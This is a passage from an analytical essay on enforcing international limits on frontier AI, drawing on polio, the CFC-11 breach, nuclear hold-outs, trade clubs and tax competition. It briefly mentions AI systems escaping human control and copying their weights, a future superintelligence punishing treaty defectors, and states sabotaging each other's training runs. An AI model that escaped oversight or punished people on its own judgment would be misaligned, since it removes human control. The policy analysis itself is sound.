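Other countries' efforts also made a large difference. In eight of the 21 countries, the imported virus failed to establish itself, and their median vaccination rate was 83%. In the other 13, where outbreaks lasted more than six months, the median was 52%. Barrett uses an R₀ of about 6 for polio, which gives a threshold of 83%. The exact match is partly luck, since a national average can hide badly protected districts, but the pattern fits the model. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link good, but protecting one's own children from it is closer to a weaker-link good, because a country that vaccinated well kept most of the benefit whatever Kano did.

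The boycott was public from the start, so health officials only had to detect its effects. Laboratories took a median of 51 days from the first case of paralysis to confirm an imported virus. Large-scale vaccination began after a median of 92 days.

The boycott ended mainly through persuasion. The UN sent Ibrahim Gambari, a Nigerian diplomat whose father was a northern Muslim emir. The Organization of the Islamic Conference backed vaccination, and Islamic scholars issued rulings in favour of it. WHO officials made sure the governor knew that travellers from Kano might need vaccinating before the pilgrimage to Mecca. UNICEF supplied vaccine made in Indonesia, a Muslim country, which let Kano claim that it was getting a safer product, although Nigeria had already been using Indonesian vaccine for years. Kaufmann and Feldbaum could not establish which of these steps was decisive, and some of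 the people they interviewed suspected a private political deal.

Nigeria remained a source of polio infection for a decade. Etsano, Shuaib and colleagues (2013) counted 25 polio-free countries that had imported the virus from Nigeria since 2003, in *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication*. Africa was certified free of wild polio 20 years after the original target for the world, according to *Descriptive epidemiology of poliomyelitis cases due to wild poliovirus*.

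Afghanistan and Pakistan are now the only countries where polio is endemic. Pakistan had reported 11 cases in 2026 by the start of December (Xinhua, *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026*, 2026). Afghanistan had 50 by early November, compared with 21 in all of 2025 (Herriman, *Polio*, 2026). Afghan officials attribute the rise to refugees returning from Pakistan (Xinhua, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*, 2026), while Herriman notes that the virus in Pakistan's Khyber district is genetically linked to Afghanistan. The two countries plan to vaccinate at the same time from 12 December. Cases worldwide have fallen by more than 99.9% since 1988, but every other country has to keep vaccinating as long as these two have the virus.

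### The CFC-11 breach

Damage to the ozone layer depends on total emissions from all countries, so protecting it is a summation good. Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, partly because of its trade measures and its fund for poorer members. From 2010, the protocol banned new production of CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers had used to make insulating foam.

Worldwide CFC-11 emissions should then have kept falling, but they began to rise in 2013. In 2016, the scientists who monitored the gas were still asking whether the cause was new emissions or a change in how the atmosphere circulated. They reported in May 2018 that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter. A year later, Rigby, Park and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China. They couldn't identify the industry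 responsible, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, but journalists and environmental investigators had already found Chinese foam makers using CFC-11.

Eastern China's emissions were about 7,000 tonnes a year before 2013. They rose to about 15,000 in 2014–2017 and fell to 5,000 in 2019, after the Chinese authorities closed some illegal plants. The breach thus lasted about five years before anyone reported it and ended within about two years of becoming public.

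The new emissions reduced the benefit of other countries' cuts but did not cancel it. Scientists concluded that the world had probably avoided a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery. But in 2019, eastern China may still have held up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than it would have without the new production, much of it in foam that will leak for years. That is more than seven years' emissions at the 2014–2017 rate.

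The breach saved private companies money on foam, and China's government could stop them without giving up anything it valued. But a five-year delay would ruin an AI agreement of the kind described earlier, in which a cheater came out ahead if its rival took seven months to notice.

### The nuclear hold-outs

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, recognizes five nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept international inspections. The treaty is an example of mutual restraint, and the states in the table wanted the weapons that members without them agree to forgo.

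| State | Relation to the treaty | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| India | Never joined | Tested in 1974 and 1998 |
| Pakistan | Never joined | Tested in 1998, weeks after India |
| Israel | Never joined | Widely believed to have them, but has never confirmed it |
| North Korea | Joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 | First tested in 2006 |
| South Africa | Joined in 1991 | Built six, then dismantled them before joining |

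In 1992, international inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium didn't match their samples. The discovery didn't stop its nuclear weapons program. North Korea went on to negotiate, accept aid and leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only four states outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have them today, so most states did not follow the hold-outs. One reason is that countries still benefit from each other's restraint when another country builds a bomb. Brazil and Argentina are each safer if the other has no bomb, whether or not India has one. A new nuclear state mainly endangers its rivals, and India's rival Pakistan did follow it. Japan and South Korea could probably have followed North Korea, but they had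 American protection.

Making a nuclear bomb is slow and requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium. After India's 1974 test, the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed to control what they sold. Supporters of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also came to accept some of the countries that refused to join. In 2008 the same exporters exempted India from their rules, although it still had nuclear weapons and hadn't joined the treaty. The exemption brought India under more inspection, but it also showed other governments that a country could stay out of the treaty and eventually have the restrictions lifted.

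### Which of these does frontier AI resemble?

The cases differ mainly in what the hold-out wanted. Most countries with smallpox wanted to be rid of it but lacked the means. North Korea wanted a bomb, so technical help and better information could not remove its motive. An agreement on frontier AI could face each of the four problems, from different countries or from the same one.

| Source of an AI breach | Closest case | What might end it |
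|---|---|---|
| A government can't supervise its own developers | Smallpox | Money, training and equipment |
| A government doubts the danger or distrusts those who warn of it | Polio | Evidence from people it trusts, and a way to change course without embarrassment |
| A company secretly breaks its own country's rules | CFC-11 | Discovery, then action by that country |
| A government wants the capability for power or security | Nuclear weapons | Security guarantees, or costs high enough to outweigh the gain |

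The nuclear comparison matters most for the states near the frontier, because they already have the skills and want the results. AI is a harder case partly because a more capable system may earn a government money, while a nuclear arsenal costs it money. A secret training run also leaves nothing in the air for neighbouring countries to detect, unlike CFC-11 emissions.

The polio case may be relevant to AI. A government that thinks warnings about frontier AI are a foreign plot to hold it back will not respond well to more warnings from the same foreigners. Evaluators from countries it considers friendly might be more persuasive.

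A limit on AI could also weaken because it works. "Towards the endgame and beyond" observes that people have less reason to accept a vaccine once the disease is rare, and that the few who refuse then matter more. If a limit on AI prevents disasters for ten years, some governments may conclude that the danger was never real.

### Could an AI breach be irreversible?

The hold-outs damaged these efforts but ended none of them. There are good reasons to doubt that an AI agreement would also survive a breach.

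An AI failure could spread much faster than these earlier ones. Poliovirus took months to travel from Nigeria to Indonesia, so health workers had time to vaccinate along the way, though they often used that time badly. A thief or an escaped AI system could copy a model's weights to another continent within hours, and nobody could be sure of finding every copy. The damage may also be harder to repair. The polio vaccine existed before the boycott, and the ozone layer recovers by itself once emissions stop, but there is no tested remedy for a highly capable AI system that has escaped human control.

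The other countries also stayed strong enough to respond. Kano's governor had to deal with the UN, the United States and much of the Muslim world. A state that gained a decisive lead through AI might be able to ignore outside pressure. North Korea is a mild example of this, since its weapons have made outsiders much more cautious about using force against it.

The nuclear record offers only limited reassurance. If each of the four states that built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty had carried a 20% chance of causing a nuclear war, the world would still have had a 41% chance of avoiding one. The lack of a nuclear war so far therefore doesn't show that the risk was small.

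However, breaching an AI limit does not always release a model. If inspectors find an illegal model while it is still in one data centre, its owner can delete it, whereas nobody can recover CFC-11 that has leaked. A stolen or escaped copy of a large model also needs many powerful chips to run, which the authorities can look for, although more efficient models will make this harder. Predictions of irreversible failure have also been wrong before. The many nuclear states Kennedy predicted never appeared, and South Africa gave up nuclear weapons it had already built.

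These arguments apply to different stages of a violation. Training a model beyond the limit is usually reversible for a while, but publishing its weights, losing control of it or using it to gain a decisive lead may not be. The time between these stages depends partly on where governments set the limit. If they set it well below the level they fear, they might lose months of work and some trust from a first violation, as happened with the CFC-11 breach. If they set it just short of that level, they may discover the violation only after the damage is permanent.

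## How can members make staying out cost more than joining?

A state that stays out of a frontier AI limit keeps the benefits of its own AI and shares in whatever safety the members' restraint provides. Members can change that by penalizing outsiders, paying them to join, or reserving some benefits for themselves. Unlike a threat to resume racing, these economic incentives don't bring back the danger the limit exists to prevent.

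### Cutting off trade

In the earlier group of ten states, each defector gains 20 and adds a 10% chance of a disaster in which every state loses 100. If nine states keep the limit, the tenth gains 10 on balance by staying out. But if members refuse to trade with outsiders, and both sides lose 3 from each broken trading relationship, the tenth state would lose 27 in trade by staying out, so it does better to join.

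A trade ban has the opposite effect when few states have joined, because a new member also loses its trade with everyone still outside.

| Other states that have joined | Trade saved by joining | Gain from staying out, before trade | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 27 | 10.0 | Join |
| 8 | 21 | 11.0 | Join |
| 7 | 15 | 11.9 | Join |
| 6 | 9 | 12.7 | Stay out |
| 0 | −27 | 16.1 | Stay out |

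The ban turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt that ends with either all ten states joining or all ten staying out. A minimum-participation clause can help by delaying the ban until eight states have ratified.

### How the Montreal Protocol grew

About two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in 1989. From 1990, members stopped buying CFCs from non-members, and later also products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that exports to non-members also counted towards the exporter's own consumption from 1993. A member that sold 100 tonnes to a non-member therefore had 100 tonnes less to use at home, which gave it a reason to press its customers to join.

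Members also considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but didn't contain them, such as some electronics. They dropped the idea in 1993 as impractical.

Members of the Montreal Protocol had their own reason to carry out the threat to cut off trade. If they alone had cut CFCs, production could have moved to countries outside the treaty, which economists call leakage. Barrett argues that the treaty succeeded because the trade restrictions prevented leakage, so members gained by enforcing them. Other governments could see this, and most joined before the restrictions did them much harm. Eventually every country joined.

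The threat did not persuade China and India, which had large domestic markets and argued that rich countries had caused the damage. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of giving up CFCs. It began with $160 million for three years, and donors promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also got ten more years to phase out the chemicals. In the meantime, rich countries could produce up to 15% above their own limits to supply developing countries, which gave those countries less reason to build new factories. The OECD counted 163 ratifications by 1997.

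Members gain from paying a reluctant state to join if its joining is worth more to them than it costs that state. In the ten-state example, each of the nine members gains 10 when the tenth joins, and the tenth needs just over 10 to agree. The nine could pay 1.2 each and still gain 8.8 each. But if all ten states are alike, each would rather be the one that holds out for payment. Montreal's fund limited this problem by covering only the extra costs of switching, and only for developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person.

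A similar fund for AI would be harder to protect from blackmail, because a government could raise its price by building more data centres and getting closer to dangerous AI. It is safer to pay states that have little AI industry and want access to the technology than to pay a state that threatens to race.

The Montreal Protocol also dealt with a problem that turned out to be fairly cheap to solve. In 1987, American companies sold more than $500 million worth of CFCs a year, and equipment worth over $128 billion depended on them. Industry argued that no affordable substitutes existed, but many firms gave up CFCs faster and at lower cost than anyone had predicted. The penalties and payments therefore only had to outweigh a modest temptation to keep using CFCs, and they still didn't prevent the later CFC-11 breach.

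Other treaties have used trade restrictions with less success. Shepherd (2014), in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*, notes that the conventions on endangered species and hazardous waste also restrict trade with non-members. The United States has never ratified the hazardous waste convention, which makes staying out easier by allowing members to make separate trade arrangements with outsiders.

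### What a climate club would need

Climate treaties show what happens when countries can stay out with little penalty. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a treaty must attract members, make them comply and require a great deal of them, all at once. The Kyoto Protocol did none of these things. The United States stayed out. Canada joined, but by 2005 its emissions were about 30% above its target. After the US refused to ratify, Canada and Japan also made their own ratification conditional on more generous accounting rules, so the US refusal helped them weaken the treaty. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, Barrett thinks the Paris Agreement has a similar weakness, because it gives countries no assurance that others will contribute.

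In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" to deal with free-riding. Members would adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his simulation of 15 regions, no club that made serious emission cuts was stable without a tariff. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few percent was enough for very high participation. With a price of $100, even a 10% tariff did not persuade every region to join.

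The tariff needed to make countries join rises quickly with the carbon price, because deeper emissions cuts are disproportionately expensive. If the cost of cutting each extra tonne rises steadily, a carbon price four times as high costs a country about 16 times as much. Doubling a small tariff only roughly doubles the harm to a country that stays out, and so the pressure on it to join.

Tariffs large enough to persuade an outsider to join may also be too painful for members to impose. Barrett doubts that strong trade restrictions would be credible or that other countries would see them as legitimate. Milder border taxes on the emissions released in making imports would offset leakage but not solve the free-riding problem. They are also hard to calculate, since two identical products from the same country can have very different carbon footprints.

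A club for frontier AI would have the same difficulty as Nordhaus's $100 club if governments expected AI to bring them great wealth or military power. The penalty would also have to rise as AI became more valuable, or a tariff that kept a state in at first would stop working.

### Losing access

Members may be able to influence outsiders more easily if they control something the outsiders can't do without. Barrett describes how this works in the World Trade Organization (WTO). After the United States imposed steel tariffs in 2002, a WTO panel and then an appeals panel ruled against it. The European Union prepared its own tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a battleground state in the coming presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin.

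The EU never had to carry out its threat. The US never considered leaving the WTO, because it would have risked losing the low tariffs that members give each other. But Barrett points out that the long delay before retaliation probably made breaking the rules worthwhile. A similar delay would be much more serious if a state could gain a lasting lead in AI while the panels deliberated.

Wagman's proposed US-China treaty draws on her work against money laundering, where countries cooperate without much trust. FATF, whose risk group she used to chair, assesses how well countries control illicit finance and puts those with serious weaknesses on a grey or black list. Banks elsewhere then tend to check transactions with a listed country more closely, charge more for them or refuse them. FATF's network includes more than 200 jurisdictions (FATF, 2026). The European Commission's *Anti-money laundering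 and countering the financing of terrorism at international level* describes a separate EU process for identifying high-risk countries.

Most countries want to get off FATF's grey list quickly. When Kuwait and Papua New Guinea were added in February, both made high-level political commitments to carry out action plans, according to *FATF Gray-lists Kuwait, Papua New Guinea* (2026). Banks impose much of the punishment without another vote by governments, because they want to avoid fines and bad customers. An equivalent list for AI could lead chipmakers, cloud companies and insurers to avoid countries with lax rules.

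The method is much weaker against the countries that run the system. *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 2026) reported on 3 December that FATF and two other international bodies had found that US efforts against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons proliferation fell short. Few banks can avoid the US the way they can avoid Papua New Guinea, because they need dollars. An AI regime that depended on American chips and models would have the same trouble punishing the United States.

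Access to advanced AI could become a benefit of membership. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes how the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026, three days after its release. The same month, according to Michael West Media's *G7 debate trusted partners access to cutting-edge US AI*, G7 governments discussed giving "trusted partners" wider access to advanced American models, which could help them defend better against cyberattacks. Both cases show that governments now see access as something they can grant or withhold, though neither involved a reward for joining a safety treaty.

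Such a benefit will attract new members only if outsiders want it and cannot get a good substitute. A state without its own frontier developers might accept a limit in return for reliable access to safe models, but a state that can build comparable models gives up little by refusing. The members must also provide access without handing over the model weights, or they will equip a state that may later leave.

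### Who does the punishing?

Punishing an outsider is itself a public good. A member that cuts off trade loses business, while every member benefits if the outsider joins. In the ten-state example, the last outsider joins if it stands to lose more than 10 in trade, so bans by four members are enough and the other five can keep trading. Each of the nine would prefer to keep trading, but if too many wait for others to impose bans, the outsider stays out.

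The form of the punishment determines how easily the members can provide it:

- **Tariffs mostly add up.** Each country that imposes one increases the pressure, and one country's refusal weakens the penalty without ending it.
- **An embargo is closer to a weakest-link good.** If an outsider needs a certain kind of chip, a single willing seller with enough supply can defeat everyone else's ban.
- **Punishment by one strong state is a best-shot good.** If a large economy can do the outsider as much harm as four ordinary members, it can enforce the treaty alone.

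Best-shot punishment avoids the need to persuade many members to share the cost, if the strong state cares enough to bear it alone. In the example, that state's expected gain from bringing in the outsider is 10, so it would give up trade worth up to 10. However, the treaty then depends on that state's judgment, and no other state may be able to punish it.

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) suggest making enforcement a condition of membership. Their proposed organization would certify countries whose AI rules met international standards. To keep its certificate, a country would have to write trade restrictions against uncertified countries into its own law. Governments would then have to organize and use political capital to stop the restrictions, rather than to start them as they normally do.

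Such a rule works best if members would also lose their certificates for failing to enforce it against each other. In the ten-state example, a member that kept trading with the outsider would save 3 but could lose trade worth 24 with the other eight members. Those eight would have to be willing to punish a valuable trading partner, which is harder than promising to do so.

Enforcement is expensive, but the expense can improve a treaty by raising the number of members it needs. In the earlier example of a fixed job that cost 1.5 and was worth 1 to each of ten states, enforcement was free, only two states joined, and the ten earned 17 in total. If enforcement instead costs each member 3, the treaty is worthwhile only with at least five members, so five join, and the ten states earn 27.5 after paying for enforcement. None of the five can leave without ending the treaty. If enforcement costs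 more than 8.5 per member, the treaty isn't worthwhile even with all ten states in it.

Evidence from actual treaties also favours economic enforcement. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects. Those with enforcement provisions linked to trade and finance were the most likely to succeed. That may partly be because governments are more willing to accept enforcement on subjects where they already expect to comply.

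### Four plans for an AI holdout

Trager and colleagues would punish a holdout through trade. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would add force as a last resort. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on rival states' ability to sabotage each other's projects. *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) would leave the punishment to a future superintelligence. The table shows how the plans would affect a small holdout and a leading one.

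| Plan | A small state that needs foreign chips | The United States or China |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | Loses chips and export markets | Could take a large part of the market with it |
| MIRI draft | Loses chips, then faces sanctions and possibly force | Can veto council action, so others may have to act alone |
| Sabotage | Any capable rival can disable its project | A rival can disable its project but risks retaliation |
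| Punishment by AI | May lose its gains after it succeeds | May lose its gains after it succeeds |

Certification has worked in aviation. The US can bar a country's airlines if that country's safety oversight falls short of international standards, and China recognizes foreign flight crew licences only if they meet those standards. Under a similar system for AI, members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and exports of chips and other inputs to those countries. They would also agree not to supply a buyer that another member had refused.

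The import ban might be hard to apply. A customs officer can't tell whether a company used an uncertified model to design a machine or write its software, just as Montreal's members couldn't easily identify goods made with CFCs. The chip ban looks more practical because chip production is concentrated. But Trager and colleagues warn that if one or a few key markets left, others could follow one after another. Their plan also covers only civilian AI, so a government could have its army do the most dangerous work and remain certified.

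MIRI's broader draft would have the US and China lead a coalition that denies non-members AI chips and the means to make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US-China agreement without global enforcement might last a couple of years before some other developer did. They think the two countries could draw or pressure nearly all other countries into joining, which seems plausible as long as most states depend on foreign chips.

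A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable. If it then worked towards superintelligence, it could still face force. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions didn't stop North Korea's weapons programme, and they mention stronger options, such as chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. The penalty would then be automatic unless other countries acted to prevent it, as with Trager's trade rules.

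Except in emergencies, members would restrict trade, freeze assets, impose visa bans and appeal to the UN Security Council before using force. If those measures failed, a member could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. That member would have to explain its aims publicly and stop once the threat had ended. Other members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression.

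That promise would be most valuable if the target were a member, but also hardest to believe. The treaty's council would begin with only the US and China and could act only by consensus, so either country could block a finding that it had broken the limit. The other could still attack under the treaty's self-defence clause, but it would be bombing the data centres of another nuclear power and hoping that country kept its promise not to retaliate. The plan is therefore more convincing against a small holdout than against the US or China.

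Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of attack already exists without a treaty. They call it "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. If one state tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals could tamper with training, attack cooling systems or power plants, or finally strike the data centres. They consider a purely voluntary moratorium unworkable because, without a threat of force, states would break it.

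This is a best-shot deterrent. A state must expect sabotage if even one capable rival finds its project unacceptable, so the rivals don't have to agree or share the cost. But because one rival can act alone, mistaken sabotage is also more likely, as in the unilateralist's curse. If each of five rivals has an independent 5% chance per year of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one, there is a 23% chance that at least one will do so in a given year.

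Escalation is the main danger. A government whose data centre had just been blown up might retaliate against cities or armed forces, especially if it thought the attack was the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and prefer cyberattacks to missiles. They also want enough openness for rivals to tell a bid for superintelligence from ordinary AI services. These measures would reduce the risk, but they require much cooperation between states that are threatening each other.

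Secret sabotage is also better at delaying a project than at deterring one. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, so a hacker can damage one without leaving much evidence. But a government that blames a bad run on its engineers won't conclude that racing is futile. To deter it, the attacker must show that it can and will sabotage runs, which increases the chance of retaliation.

Under Manheim's proposal, companies and countries would publicly agree that anyone who breaks a widely supported AI agreement should lose more than they gain. A future superintelligence would probably learn of this norm from its training data. If it shared human ideas of fairness, it might refuse to reward people who broke the agreement to create it, or might punish them. Someone planning to defect would have to worry about this even if no government could stop them, so the proposal doesn't require an army or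 a trade ban.

The penalty would have to be large if punishment were unlikely. Leaving aside the danger of a disaster, suppose a state gains G from defecting and the AI punishes it with probability q. The prospect deters the state only if the net loss when punished is more than

G(1 − q)/q

With a gain of 20 and a 50% chance of punishment, the loss has to exceed 20 to deter a government. With a 10% chance, it has to exceed 180. A government that expects to make its AI obey will think punishment even less likely. Manheim replies that an AI that ignores promises and widely shared norms would be untrustworthy for its creators too. That is a good reason not to build one, but a government willing to break the limit has probably already convinced itself that its own AI will be loyal.

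The punishment also would not protect anyone from the risk of building the system. The AI could penalize its creators only after they had made it, and only if it turned out well enough to enforce the agreement. If it turned out badly, the other countries would suffer along with the one that broke the limit.

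## What changes if the world splits into smaller jurisdictions?

Fragmentation divides the world into more and smaller jurisdictions that decide independently. More states must then all comply with a limit, and each state's smaller size changes what it gains and loses by defecting. Holding the world's population and wealth fixed while varying only the number of states that share them isolates the effect of size.

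### What a small state loses and gains

In the earlier ten-state example, each state lost 100 in a disaster, for a world total of 1,000, and a lone defector created a 10% chance of disaster. If the same total loss were split evenly among forty states, each would lose 25. The first state to defect would then expect to lose 2.5, compared with 10 in the ten-state world. Whether the smaller state defects depends on whether its gain from defecting shrinks too.

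| Share of the world | Expected loss from defecting first | Gain if it is the same at any size | Gain if it shrinks with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 5% | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2.5% | 2.5 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 1% | 1 | 5 | 0.5 |

If hosting an AI developer earns 5 regardless of the host's size, every state with less than 5% of the world defects. If the gain shrinks in proportion to size, the gain is always half the state's expected loss, and a state of any size refrains as long as the others do. In an intermediate case, the gain grows with the square root of size, and one of forty equal states would earn 2.5, exactly what it expects to lose.

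Even with a proportional gain, a limit among small states is easier to disrupt. A state still defects once seven others have, and seven is most of a group of ten but less than a fifth of a group of forty.

Fees, tax and investment come closest to being a fixed gain, whatever a country's population. A developer needs a certain amount of land, electricity and permission, and may pay much the same for them in a country of one million people as in a country of 100 million. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has little more than 0.1% of the world's people. In May 2025 it began building a campus that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes as the largest such AI deployment outside the United States. The campus shows that a small country can host a very large AI project, though this one doesn't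 breach any limit.

Ordinary military advantages from AI, such as better planning and targeting, are worth less to smaller states because they have fewer forces to direct. But a decisive military advantage might be worth as much to a small state as to a large one, or more if the small state has dangerous neighbours. To get it, the state would have to control the AI system itself, and a government that only leases out land and supplies electricity does not.

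### Death is not diluted

If the disaster kills everyone, citizens of a small state are in as much danger as citizens of a large one. The state's expected loss drops from 10 to 2.5 only because it has fewer people. Suppose the world has 1,000 people and each loses 1 by dying. With ten states, each has 100 people, and if one defects, each of its citizens faces an expected loss of 0.1 and gains 0.05 from hosting. With forty states, each has 25 people. If one defects, each of its citizens still faces an expected loss of 0.1 but gains 0.2, because fewer people share the same hosting gain, and this is why the small state defects.

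A small state that takes the extinction risk seriously has little reason to defect, which weakens the argument that small states will free-ride on the caution of large ones. Suppose each citizen would want at least $1 million to accept a 10% risk of death, and hosting a dangerous project would bring in $10 billion. A government acting for its citizens would agree only if it had fewer than 10,000 of them, which rules out almost every country. If the government thought the risk was 0.01%, and citizens wanted proportionally less to accept it, a country of up to 10 million people might agree. A small state that dismisses the risk can therefore be paid fairly cheaply to host the project, and having more governments makes it more likely that at least one will dismiss it.

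The size of the country doesn't change the choice for a ruler who keeps the money personally, because the payment and the danger to the ruler's own life stay the same.

The free-riding argument works better for disasters that mainly destroy wealth. If a cyberattack cost the world $1 trillion and each country lost in proportion to its wealth, a state with 10% of the world's wealth would lose $100 billion and a state with 2.5% would lose $25 billion. Buchholz and Sandler discuss the general form of this argument, the "exploitation hypothesis", which goes back to Mancur Olson in 1965. It holds that the rich carry a disproportionate share of the burden when contributions to a public good are voluntary.

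Suppose one state has 60% of the world's wealth and forty others have 1% each, and hosting again earns 5. The large state expects to lose 60 by defecting first, so it refrains. Each small state expects to lose only 1, so all forty defect, and the chance of disaster reaches 98.5%. The large state would do better to pay them not to defect, since each would refrain for a payment of 4, or 160 in total, and it otherwise expects to lose 591.

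Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, also conclude that weakest-link treaties that allow payments are most stable when one or two states want much more protection than the rest and pay them to provide it. Even a treaty that includes every state can be stable in these conditions, and small agreements are not necessarily easier to form than large ones. However, treaties tend to achieve little under the conditions that make them stable.

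### Why small jurisdictions undercut large ones

According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will push AI development towards places with minimal oversight. The paper treats this warning as part of a wider belief that safety rules slow developers too much. Economists who study tax competition have a theory about which jurisdictions would offer the lightest rules.

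In the model that Kanbur and Keen (1993) set out in *Jeux Sans Frontieres*, two countries of equal length lie side by side, but one has more people. Each government taxes a single good and wants as much revenue as possible. People can buy the good across the border, at a travel cost of δ per unit of distance. If θ is the small country's population divided by the large country's, the equilibrium tax rates, as Yaşar (2025) restates them in *International Commodity-Tax Competition and Asymmetric Producer Prices*, are

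small country: δ(1 + 2θ)/3

large country: δ(2 + θ)/3

A small country sets a lower tax rate because the cut loses it a little revenue from its few residents and gains it a lot from foreign shoppers. A large country that did the same would give up revenue on a big home market to attract a few shoppers from a small one.

Suppose δ is 10 and the countries have populations of 1 and 10. The small country charges a tax of 4 and the large one 7, and 30% of the large country's residents shop abroad. The small country collects 16 and the large one 49, for a total of 65. If the same population were split evenly, both countries would charge 10 and collect 55 each. Kanbur and Keen concluded that differences in size make tax competition more wasteful and harm both countries. But the small country still collects 16 per unit of population, compared with 10 under an even split, so its residents may not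 mind.

Sam Bucovetsky reached a similar result in 1991 for taxes on capital, which Wilson explains in *Theories of Tax Competition*. In his model, two regions have identical residents but different populations, and each funds public services by taxing the capital firms use there. Investors move their capital until it earns the same after tax in both places. When a large region raises its tax, it lowers the return investors can get everywhere, so they have less reason to leave. In a simple linear version, raising the tax by 1 increases local firms' cost of capital by only 0.2 in a region with 80% of the market, but by 0.975 in a region with 2.5%.

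The small region therefore sets the lower tax and attracts more capital per worker, and its workers earn higher wages. Wilson notes that if the difference in size is big enough, the small region's residents are better off than they would be without tax competition. He also cites work by William Hoyt showing that tax rates rise as the number of competing regions falls. By the same logic, fragmentation would lower tax rates even if all the regions were the same size.

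Applied to AI, the theory implies that a country with few developers of its own has the most to gain from light rules. It gives up little at home and may attract projects from everywhere else. But the theory depends on several assumptions:

- **Only two jurisdictions compete.** Agrawal, Bagh and Mardan (2025), in *Sensitivity versus size*, showed that with three or more, and people spread unevenly, a small jurisdiction may set the higher tax. Massachusetts has crowded borders with both Connecticut and Rhode Island, so it can gain more shoppers by cutting its tax than either of its smaller neighbours. Among US counties that set a higher sales tax than their neighbours, only 16% also have the largest population.
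- **Production costs are the same everywhere.** Yaşar found that if costs are sufficiently higher in the small country, its own residents shop in the large one.
- **Businesses don't care about the size of the local market.** Wilson describes a model in which a large country attracts a foreign company because its customers are there.

The evidence from real taxes is mixed as well. Pieretti and Zanaj cite a study of the 1990s that found no clear correlation between a country's population and its tax rate on capital.

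AI developers may care more about speed than about taxes. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* (2026) estimated that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, and that companies should be willing to pay at least double US electricity prices to open a year sooner. It ranked the United States and the UAE as the most competitive, largely because major projects move fastest there. A small state that can't supply power quickly will therefore attract few developers, even if its rules are light. But if a limit would leave a finished data centre idle for a year, its owner would have a strong reason to look for a jurisdiction that allowed the work.

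Tax models also suggest which kind of agreement small states would accept. Kanbur and Keen found that a minimum rate set between the two rates the countries would choose separately benefits both, while a common rate in that range hurts the small country. In the example above, a common rate of 7 would cut the small country's revenue from 16 to 7. A minimum of 5 would increase the small country's revenue to 17.5 and the large country's from 49 to about 56, because the large country could then raise its own rate to 7.5. The small country would still have the lower rate, so it would keep some of its foreign customers.

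A minimum safety standard for AI might therefore be easier to agree on than identical rules, but it would still have to be strict enough to rule out dangerous systems.

### What small states lack

A small state's permission to train a frontier model is of little use to a developer that has no chips to put there. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counted 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. At the end of 2025, five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, according to the research organization Epoch AI. Most small states couldn't train a frontier model unless one of these companies, or a Chinese competitor, chose to work there.

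But computing power is spreading. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists plans for almost 24 gigawatts in six countries outside the US, China and Europe, including the UAE, South Korea and Brazil. It projects that the rest of the world will hold about 11% of global AI computing power by the end of the decade.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, points out that a government with legal authority over a data centre on its territory may still be unable to restrict its use or obtain its data. That depends on the government's power to enforce its rules, on existing international agreements and on whether the company cooperates. This makes it harder for a small host to seize a frontier system, but it also means that a host might be unable to enforce a limit it wanted to impose.

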